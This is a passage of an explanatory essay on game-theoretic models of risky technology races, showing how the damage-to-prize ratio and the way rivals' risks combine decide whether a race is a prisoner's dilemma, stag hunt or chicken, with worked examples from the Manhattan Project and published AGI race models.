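# Multiple equilibria and stag-hunt structure in risky technology races

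## Background: races that endanger everyone, and the stag hunt

In a risky technology race, competitors try to be the first to develop a powerful technology. Each can gain ground by cutting precautions, but doing so raises the chance of a disaster that would harm all of them, including the careful ones. Economists and political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to study whether rivals who all fear the disaster will risk it anyway. The answer depends on how bad the disaster would be compared with the value of winning and, in some races, on what each rival expects the others to do.

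### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 a handful of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the energy released set off further fusion, the fireball might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, reported this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Germany also had a nuclear programme, and whichever side finished first could expect a decisive advantage in the war.

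The economist Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) opens with this episode and quotes memoirs from both sides. Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased at the prospect of ruling over a burning planet. For anyone who took the danger seriously, stopping to make sure would take time and could lose the war, while pressing on risked a fire that would kill both Germans and Americans, whichever side started it.

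The memoirs need some historical correction. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that he had worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, and that more detailed calculations at Los Alamos settled the question. The journalist John Horgan later published the interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Enrico Fermi's offer of bets on the atmosphere at the first test, in July 1945, was a joke to relieve the tension. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), the much-repeated story that Compton agreed to proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Bethe rejected it outright: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."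 Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Fear of igniting the atmosphere did not stop the German programme either. According to Nautilus, the German physicists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets.

So the danger was imaginary, but some of the people in charge believed in it for a time, and people act on what they believe. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying for years. Polborn also gives a reason not to trust calculations too much. In an early hydrogen-bomb test, the yield was two and a half times the prediction because the designers had treated lithium-7, an isotope in the fuel, as nearly inert. He sees the same structure in AI development, where looser restrictions make a system more competitive but also make a catastrophe more likely.

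### Four games in one table

Suppose two rivals must each choose to be cautious (take precautions and lose some speed) or reckless (cut precautions and gain speed). Each of the four possible outcomes has a payoff for each rival, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that rival overall. If chance affects part of an outcome, such as who wins or whether disaster strikes, the payoff is the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the two rivals are in the same position, one set of four payoffs describes them both. In the labels below, the first letter stands for a rival's own choice and the second for the other's.

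| | Other is cautious | Other is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: cautious | CC | CR |
| Own choice: reckless | RC | RR |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best response whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In a Nash equilibrium, the players may all prefer another outcome but be unable to reach it by changing their choices separately.

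The game depends on whether it is better to be cautious (CC) or reckless (RC) against a cautious rival, and whether it is better to be cautious (CR) or reckless (RR) against a reckless one. Each comparison can go either way, which gives four games. In *Evolution and the social contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) moves from one game to the next by changing RC or RR, one at a time, while keeping CC at 3 and CR at 1. His examples cover three of the games, and the remaining combination of the same numbers gives the fourth, chicken.

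| Game | RC | RR | Order of payoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution dominant | 2 | 0 | CC > RC > CR > RR | Both cautious |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 2 | CC > RC ≥ RR > CR | Both cautious, or both reckless |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | RC > CC > RR > CR | Both reckless |
| Chicken | 4 | 0 | RC > CC > CR > RR | One cautious, one reckless |

(The stag hunt and chicken also have an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with particular odds.)

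In the prisoner's dilemma, recklessness is dominant, so both rivals end up with 2 although both could have had 3. Promising caution does not help, because each would do better by breaking the promise even if certain that the other would keep it. In the stag hunt, each player's best choice is to match the other's. A player who is sure of the other's caution has no reason to be reckless, but one who expects recklessness has no reason to hold back. In chicken, each player's best choice is the opposite of the other's. A second reckless competitor would add so much danger that conceding is better than joining in, so one side races while the other gives way, and each would prefer to be the one that races. Where caution is dominant, a player does better by being cautious even against a reckless rival.

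Skyrms illustrates three of the games with two men in a rowing boat, an example he adapts from David Hume. In the first, the men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and there is a hot dinner across the lake. Each will row whatever the other does. In the second, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if and only if the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. In the third, each man has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both are very tired. Both would rather get home than camp on the shore, yet neither will row, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

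The last two cases differ in what it takes to make a race safer. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma will keep cutting precautions until something changes their payoffs, such as a penalty they cannot escape. In a stag hunt, changing what rivals expect of each other can be enough.

### From Rousseau's hunters to the security dilemma

The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. He imagines early humans hunting a deer. Each knows that the hunt will succeed only if he stays at his post, but if a hare comes within his reach, he chases it "without scruple" and hardly cares that his companions lose their prey. Rousseau meant to illustrate the short-sightedness of people who scarcely thought about the next day. The modern game is about mistrust, which plays no part in his version.

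Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, lists what the story leaves open, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays at his post. He then supposes that a hare is worth 3 and any hunter can catch one alone, while a share of the deer is worth 4 but a man who hunts deer by himself gets nothing. A hunter who thinks his partner equally likely to hunt deer or hare can expect only 2 from hunting deer, so he will sensibly hunt hare, even though both men know they would do better hunting deer together. Deer becomes the better choice once he thinks the chance of his partner hunting deer is above three in four. Skyrms also notes that economists sometimes call this an assurance game, after a 1967 article by Amartya Sen. It is also known as a trust dilemma. With more hunters, each has to trust more people, and Hume wrote that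 two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the parable to arms. States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, so a policy that works well if others cooperate may be disastrous if they do not. In his stag-hunt version, a state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while the others are disarmed, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and finally being disarmed while the others are armed (CC > RC > RR > CR in the notation above). Jervis argues that a state may still fear that a rival will give up the outcome the rival itself likes best, because the rival might misunderstand the situation, act on impulse, or doubt some third member of the group. Voicing this fear makes things worse, because a state that learns it is under suspicion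 has more reason to expect the others to arm.

Jervis found a real ranking of this kind in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case where neither builds. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis, and leaving out mutual restraint would produce a case for racing in almost any rivalry.

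Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Two states that are both content with the status quo can therefore arm against each other out of fear alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, states are also driven by greed, since each gains by arming against a disarmed neighbour even when it has nothing to fear. Jervis uses both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Many later writers remember only the prisoner's dilemma, but Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a paper on coordination failures, points out that if the situation is a stag hunt, whether arming is a state's best policy depends on what the other states do.

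Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited (the payoff CR) drives the security dilemma more than anything else. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters held that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how bad CR would be, and therefore about whether the country could safely wait to see what its rival did.

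Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above and supposes that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. He allows two strategies: always be reckless, or be cautious until the other player is reckless and then retaliate in every later round. Against a player who retaliates, retaliating earns 7.5 in total and constant recklessness earns 7. Against a player who is always reckless, retaliating earns 4 and constant recklessness earns 5. Each strategy is therefore the best response to itself. But the argument only works if the same rivals meet again, and they may not if the race ends in a decisive victory or a catastrophe.

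### The damage-to-prize ratio

In an arms race of the kind Jervis describes, a state that arms while others do not endangers its neighbours, but in a risky technology race, a competitor that cuts precautions while others do not also endangers itself. The payoff RC therefore includes a share of the harm from a disaster, and whether recklessness is tempting depends on how large that expected harm is relative to the gain from winning.

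The prize, V, is what a rival gains by winning the race rather than losing it. The damage, D, is what each rival loses if the shared catastrophe happens. When these are the only two stakes, only the damage-to-prize ratio, r = D/V, matters, because doubling both stakes doubles every payoff and doesn't change how the payoffs compare. Polborn uses this when he sets the damage at 1 and measures the prize against it.

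The prize includes avoiding defeat by the rival, so the worse it would be to lose, the larger V is and the smaller r becomes. A terrible enemy can therefore make a grave risk look acceptable. Compton's remark about slavery, taken literally, makes r infinite, since no victory would justify any added chance of ending the world. Most people, as Polborn says, would accept some trade if the odds were good enough. Someone who saw the bomb as the difference between certain defeat and certain victory, and whose limit was a risk of three in a million, a figure of uncertain origin, would be treating the damage as about 333,000 times the prize. If the risk were 1%, which Polborn thinks might have been a more realistic estimate, going ahead would make sense only for someone who put that ratio below 99.

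Those calculations concern one decision-maker weighing one risk. With two rivals, the game depends on the best reply to a cautious rival and the best reply to a reckless one, and r need not affect both equally. Against a cautious rival, recklessness improves the chance of winning but creates a new danger, so it is not worthwhile if r is large enough. Against a reckless rival, much of the danger already exists. Caution then lowers the chance of winning and removes only part of the risk. If the least careful competitor alone determines the risk, caution removes none of it, and no amount of damage makes lone caution worthwhile. A rising r can therefore make caution the best reply to a cautious rival while recklessness remains the best reply to a reckless one, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The thresholds depend on how much one rival's caution reduces the risk when the other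 is reckless. If it reduces the risk a great deal, caution may become the best reply to a reckless rival first, and the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a game of chicken.

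## When caution and recklessness are both stable: the two-player calculation

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much recklessness improves a rival's chance of winning and how much it adds to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose two equally capable rivals each win with probability 1/2 if both are cautious or both are reckless. A reckless rival beats a cautious one with probability w > 1/2. Catastrophe happens with probability p0 if neither is reckless, p1 if one is, and p2 if both are. Each rival's payoff is its chance of winning times the prize V, minus the chance of catastrophe times the damage D.

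| | Other is cautious | Other is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: cautious | CC = V/2 − p0·D | CR = (1 − w)V − p1·D |
| Own choice: reckless | RC = wV − p1·D | RR = V/2 − p2·D |

In this version, the winner keeps its prize even if the catastrophe happens. This assumption suits a disaster that leaves the winner's lead intact. The numbers change somewhat if the disaster also destroys the prize.

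### The two thresholds

Take first a rival who faces a cautious opponent. By turning reckless it raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to w, which is worth (w − 1/2)V. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from p0 to p1, which costs it (p1 − p0)D. It has no reason to switch if the cost is at least as large as the gain. Dividing both by V, and then by p1 − p0, turns this into a condition on the damage-to-prize ratio r. The cautious equilibrium, in which both rivals take precautions, exists if

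r ≥ (w − 1/2) / (p1 − p0).

Against a reckless opponent, a rival who turns reckless raises its chance of winning from 1 − w to 1/2. The gain is again (w − 1/2)V, but the added risk is now p2 − p1. The reckless equilibrium, in which both rivals cut precautions, exists as long as the gain covers the cost:

r ≤ (w − 1/2) / (p2 − p1).

If the first threshold is lower than the second, every ratio between them satisfies both conditions. This range is the coexistence band.

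Suppose a reckless rival beats a cautious one 80% of the time (w = 0.8), and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if neither rival is reckless, 12% if one is and 17% if both are. Recklessness is worth 0.3 of the prize against either kind of opponent. The first reckless rival adds 0.10 to the risk and the second adds 0.05. Caution is therefore stable when r is at least 0.3/0.10 = 3, and recklessness is stable when r is at most 0.3/0.05 = 6. The next table gives the payoffs, with the prize set at 100, for values of r below, inside and above the range from 3 to 6, where both are stable.

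| r | D | CC | RC | CR | RR | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 46 | 56 | −4 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 400 | 42 | 32 | −28 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| 8 | 800 | 34 | −16 | −76 | −86 | Caution dominant |

At r = 4, if both rivals are cautious or both are reckless, either one loses 10 by switching alone. If both switched from recklessness to caution, each would gain 60.

Below the band, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, however small the damage. If both rivals are reckless, their advantages cancel and each has an even chance of winning, but they face a 17% risk of catastrophe instead of the 2% they would face if both were cautious.

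Changing w scales both ends of the band by the same factor. If recklessness won only 60% of races against a cautious rival, the band would run from 1 to 2, and at a ratio of 4 only caution would be stable. The overall level of danger does not affect the band. Risks of 30%, 40% and 45% give the same band as 2%, 12% and 17%, because the formulas contain only the differences between the risks. In this model, a developer who thinks the technology is extremely dangerous but that precautions would hardly help has little reason to take them.

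### When the catastrophe also destroys the prize

Several models of AI races assume that nobody wins anything if disaster strikes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) values a team's own success at 1, a rival team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here e is the "enmity" between teams. The prize is then e and the damage is 1 − e, so r is 4 when enmity is 0.2 and zero when enmity is 1, meaning that a team considers defeat as bad as disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that after a disaster the winner forfeits its payoff and every player also suffers a loss.

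With this change, a rival collects the prize only if it wins and the catastrophe does not happen. If the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins, the payoff is (1 − p) times the chance of winning times V, minus pD. The example becomes:

| | Other is cautious | Other is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: cautious | 0.49V − 0.02D | 0.176V − 0.12D |
| Own choice: reckless | 0.704V − 0.12D | 0.415V − 0.17D |

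Recklessness now gains 0.214 of the prize against a cautious opponent and adds 0.10 to the risk, so caution is stable from about r = 2.1. Against a reckless opponent, it gains 0.239 of the prize and adds 0.05 to the risk, so recklessness is stable up to about r = 4.8. Both thresholds are lower than before because extra risk now also puts the prize at risk. At r = 2.5, the game used to be a prisoner's dilemma, but rivals who trust each other can now stay cautious. At r = 5, recklessness used to be stable, but now only caution is stable.

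### How much risk the second reckless rival adds

The two thresholds in the basic model have the same numerator, so their order depends only on the risks. A coexistence band exists only if the second reckless rival adds less risk than the first (p2 − p1 < p1 − p0). Precautions are then strategic complements, meaning that one rival's precaution makes precaution more worthwhile for the other. If the two increases in risk are equal, the thresholds coincide and the game passes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which caution is dominant. The same rule holds when the catastrophe destroys the prize.

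Now reverse the steps in the example, so that the first reckless rival adds 0.05 and the second adds 0.10. The risks are 2%, 7% and 17%, with the same starting point and the same end point as before. Caution is now stable only from r = 6, and recklessness only up to r = 3. At a ratio of 4, with the prize at 100, the payoffs are:

| | Other is cautious | Other is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: cautious | 42 | −8 |
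| Own choice: reckless | 52 | −18 |

This is a game of chicken, because recklessness is the better reply to caution (52 against 42) and caution is the better reply to recklessness (−8 against −18). Between ratios of 3 and 6, the stable outcomes have one side cautious and the other reckless. Precautions here are strategic substitutes, meaning that one side's care makes the other's less worthwhile. Reassurance that would lead both sides to caution in a stag hunt does harm in this game, because a side that is sure of its rival's caution does better by being reckless.

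Risks can rise in this way when one careful party is enough to prevent most of the harm. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) gives vaccination as an example. Someone surrounded by vaccinated people has nobody to catch the disease from, so they lose almost nothing by skipping the vaccine, and universal vaccination is not an equilibrium. If nobody else is vaccinated, getting vaccinated may be well worth it. Even identical people therefore end up making different choices. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* finds a similar split when a computer system's reliability depends on two people's total effort and each further unit of effort helps less than the last. Unless the two have equal ratios of benefit to cost, one does all the work and the other does none.

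A technology race could have this structure if, for example, a cautious developer could contain an accident at a reckless one. If the cautious developer then became reckless too, it would remove the last safeguard and add more risk than its rival did.

### Three ways for risks to combine

Published models mostly use one of three assumptions about how the rivals' risks combine. To compare them, we keep w at 0.8 and continue to assume that the catastrophe does not affect the winner's prize. We also assume that cautious rivals cause no risk, and we set the basic risk from recklessness at 0.1.

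| Source of the risk | One reckless rival (p1) | Two reckless rivals (p2) | Risk added by the second | Coexistence band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3 to 3.33 |
| Winner's system only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.75 to 15 |
| Fixed risk once anyone is reckless | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 upward, without limit |

If accidents are independent and each reckless rival has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one of two rivals causes it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%. The second rival adds 9 percentage points rather than 10 because in one case out of ten the first causes the catastrophe anyway. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) trace the interdependence of such risks to the fact that when a loss can happen only once, a party has less reason to prevent it if somebody else may cause it anyway.

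Kunreuther and Heal had done the same calculation for two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from the bags it checks in itself but not from bags transferred from another airline, such as the one containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. In their example, an airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own baggage and a 20% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. If the other airline screens, screening saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the other does not, there is a 20% chance that a transferred bomb destroys the plane anyway, so screening saves only 0.8 × 100 = 80. If screening costs between 80 and 100, it is an equilibrium for both airlines to screen and also for neither to screen. Setting both probabilities at 0.1 and the cost of precaution at 0.3V reproduces the band from 3 to 3.33.

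The airline example stops resembling a race when precautions become very expensive. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when screening costs between 100 and 280, but above 280 both airlines are better off if neither screens. A race has no such case, because all a cautious competitor gives up is some of its chance of winning, which goes to its rival, so neither gains when both are reckless.

A band from 3 to 3.33 is narrow, so two rivals are unlikely to fall inside it. In general, the upper end of the band is 1/(1 − q) times the lower end, where q is the chance that one reckless rival causes the catastrophe, so the band nearly disappears when the risks are small and independent. Adding more parties widens it. Kunreuther and Heal find that in a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the others, the value of protecting a single machine shrinks toward zero as the number of unprotected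 machines grows.

Jensen and colleagues use independent risks as their base case. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also has each AI lab add its own hazard, and a catastrophe from any lab destroys every lab's stake. The labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. When one lab slows down, its rivals' chances of winning improve, so each of them has more to lose from a catastrophe. With three or more labs, better odds also increase what a rival gains from additional speed, which works against restraint. Gan finds that when the labs start from equal positions, rivals respond to a small act of restraint with restraint if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of labs. For two labs this threshold is zero, so any prize is enough. For three, the prize must exceed three times the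 stake, and below that level the rivals speed up.

The second assumption is that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption, and Jensen and colleagues examine it as their alternative case. If one rival is reckless, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, because that rival must win before it can do harm. If both are reckless, the risk is 0.10, because one of them will certainly win. Being cautious against a reckless rival therefore reduces the risk by only 0.02, since the cautious side wins only a fifth of the time and its caution has no effect when it loses. Recklessness remains stable until the damage is 15 times the prize.

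This upper limit increases with w. If the reckless side always beats the cautious one, being cautious alone removes no risk and the limit disappears. This happens in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, where the cautious choice is to build nothing and a lone builder wins by default. In a comment below the post, its author adds that if the loser's system could also cause doom, mutual pausing would be the only equilibrium across the upper range of risks. The upper limit returns in that case because a second reckless rival again adds risk.

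Under the third assumption, the least careful rival alone determines the risk, which reaches its full size as soon as anyone is reckless. The name for this, weakest-link risk, goes back to Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, who studied public goods whose supply equals the smallest individual contribution. Varian's example is a city wall that protects the inhabitants only as well as its lowest stretch. Nobody gains by building higher than their neighbour, so if the neighbour builds nothing, the best reply is to build nothing too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a related assumption, in which the hazard depends on the more advanced firm's capability, also yields a middle range where racing and restraint coexist.

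### RAND's one-shot model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, is based on the fixed-risk case. In the model, two countries, such as the United States and China, race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. It is certain that exactly one of them will build AGI first.

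The first country to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace still comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Should either country accelerate, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, its use to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers. They pay it even if the careful country finishes first. One country's expected payoffs are:

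| | Other country: baseline | Other country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Own choice: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

This is the calculation above in different notation. The prize V is A − B, the probability w is 1 − x, and c is the expected damage that the first reckless rival adds, (p1 − p0)D. The second reckless rival adds no further damage, so p2 = p1.

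Abraham and colleagues distinguish "two worlds" by comparing c with (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating against a country that does not. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, they call it a coordination game, in which both keeping to the baseline pace and both accelerating are equilibria, and the first is better for each country. Despite the report's title, its model yields a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small enough. In a repeated version of the model, returns along the way affect the choice.

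Numbers make it easier to see why recklessness never stops being an equilibrium here. Let A be 110, B be 10 and x be 0.2, so that accelerating gains 30. Against a country at the baseline pace, keeping to the baseline pays 60. Accelerating pays 70 if c is 20, but only 50 if c is 40, so the higher cost makes mutual caution stable. Against a country that accelerates, the comparison comes out differently:

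| Cost c | Baseline pays | Accelerating pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 | −10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4,000 | −3,970 | −3,940 | 30 |

Once one country has accelerated, the other incurs c whether or not it accelerates too. Since c appears in both of the second country's payoffs, it cancels, and the only remaining difference is that accelerating gives a better chance of being first. Mutual acceleration would therefore remain an equilibrium even if c stood for the end of civilisation. In the report's appendix, the baseline pace becomes the sole equilibrium only when x is above 0.5, meaning that a country improves its chance of being first by going slower. The report treats this as an unlikely reversal of the usual dynamic.

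Recklessness therefore persists because of the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. This assumption is more plausible for some of the dangers included in c than for others. One careless developer may be enough to put a weapon recipe into circulation, but instability between great powers seems likely to be worse when both are rushing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

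With the same numbers, the equilibria change if the second country to accelerate adds a further cost of 35 to each side. When c is 40, a country facing an accelerating rival now gets −15 by accelerating and −10 by keeping to the baseline, so caution is the best reply to either choice and the reckless equilibrium disappears. When c is 20, the added cost turns the game into chicken. If its rival holds back, a country still gets more by accelerating (70) than by keeping to the baseline (60), but if its rival accelerates, it gets less (5 rather than 10).

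## Why published models disagree about the type of game

In RAND's model, reducing the payoff for the second country to accelerate is enough to remove the reckless equilibrium. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) contains a similar pair of games, in which two players each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). With the risk set at 3/2 in the paper's units, pressing harms even the player who presses if the two players' risks add up, but the game is a stag hunt if a second press adds no risk.

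A simple example reproduces this. Suppose a player gains 1 by pressing, and the danger takes 1.5 from each player. If the rival holds back, a player who presses gains 1 and loses 1.5 in both versions. If the rival has pressed, a player who also presses still gains 1, but loses another 1.5 only if the risks add up. The paper also obtains a prisoner's dilemma, with additive risks of 3/4. Each press then gives the presser 1 and takes 0.75 from each player, so if both press, each gains 1 and loses 1.5.

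Published models differ partly because they make different assumptions about how risks combine. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from their assumptions about what a cautious rival does and whether anyone can expect a rival to be cautious.

### Building carefully and building nothing

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, somebody always builds AGI, and a cautious country builds it carefully. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong post, caution means building nothing, so if both sides are cautious, things stay as they are. The post sets the value of the status quo at 0, winning at W, losing at −W and doom at −D. Whoever gets there first loses control of the AI with probability q. A lone builder wins by default and can expect (1 − q)W − qD, so holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back if

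q ≥ W / (W + D).

If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of doom reaches 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, it changes at 1%. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued in a tweet that building AGI and using it are the same act, so deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who considers doom no worse than defeat.

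The payoff for losing does not appear in the formula. If neither side builds, neither loses, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no defeat to fear. But when both sides build carefully, each still has an even chance of coming second. In the earlier example of RAND's model, accelerating gained 30 and lost 40, so mutual caution was stable. If the payoff for coming second falls from 10 to −90, accelerating gains 60 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A worse defeat never has this effect in the LessWrong model. Against a rival who builds, it lowers the payoff for holding back by twice as much as the payoff for building, but it does not affect the choice against a rival who holds back.

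If nobody builds the technology, everyone forgoes its benefits. The post's author notes in a comment that if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, and the risk of doom is very low, both sides prefer racing to a mutual pause. In that case, they have no shared interest in caution.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also have in mind a choice between building and not building. They criticise the case for an American crash programme to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. That case assumes that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they make racing dangerous for the racer:

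- Adversaries who expect to lose their nuclear deterrent have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is complete.
- A system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely.
- Even if control holds, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

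A state faces all three dangers even if it races alone, so Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint above racing alone. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The printed table matches this stag hunt only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first. They don't calculate the numbers, so the ranking depends on how convincing their argument for the dangers is.

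We can check the ranking with one of their examples. In it, the United States is about to develop ASI and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop ASI, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of ruin and holding back carries a 20% chance. It would hold back if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

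This state considers defeat as bad as catastrophe. In the two-player calculation, this assumption made the damage-to-prize ratio zero, and the game was a prisoner's dilemma. The difference comes from what caution means. Suppose that surviving as an independent state is worth 1, whether the state wins or nobody builds ASI, and that defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. A reckless winner loses control 10% of the time, and a careful one never does. If caution means building carefully, a reckless state beats a cautious one 80% of the time.

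| Meaning of caution | CC | RC | CR | RR | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Stag hunt |
| Building carefully | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If caution means building carefully, mutual caution would be stable only once the risk from recklessness reached 37.5%, whereas if it means not building at all, any risk is enough. The second result assumes that states want only security. If they valued the status quo at 0.5, halfway between ruin at 0 and victory at 1, racing alone at a 10% risk would be worth 0.9, and they would prefer it to mutual restraint. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 50%, which is Ash's figure. The case for a stag hunt is therefore much stronger if states want only security than if they also want victory.

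### A prisoner's dilemma revised step by step

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs a supporter of racing might give and change them one at a time. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive one's decisions, so a state can develop AI under safety rules without racing.

| Step | CC | RC | CR | RR | Game |
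|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Tie between CC and RC |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The first change reflects dangers that a race would make worse, from AI takeover to nuclear instability. Laws and institutions adapt slowly, and much safety research is useful only if developers can stop when it reveals a problem. The second change reflects doubts about the value of winning. A slightly better system may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The last change attributes the benefits of international agreements and, more tentatively, of deterrence to mutual restraint.

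In this sequence, the catastrophic risks do not change the type of game, because they reduce only the payoff for mutual racing. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that most of the risks are already present when only one side races. If so, the same deduction should apply to the payoffs for racing alone and for holding back alone. The payoff for racing alone then falls to 3 at the first step, equal to the payoff for mutual restraint. A slightly larger deduction produces a stag hunt without doubts about the prize or extra benefits from cooperation, so their argument from risk is stronger than their tables suggest.

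They take no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. That may be true, but the tables don't capture it, because in them neither side's choice can affect the other's.

### The term that cancels

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, published by RAND) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment enter only in the last extension, where they could create conditions for cooperation. Without a shared catastrophe,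 the damage-to-prize ratio is zero, so the two-player calculation would predict a prisoner's dilemma. Root's last extension is compatible with a stag hunt.

The disagreement with Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more serious, because in Tan's model the size of the catastrophe has no influence on the decision to race. Two players are close to having AGI, and the game ends when one of them deploys it. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first player gets the prize V. If it is not, both players lose D. In the winner-takes-all case, a player's payoffs are:

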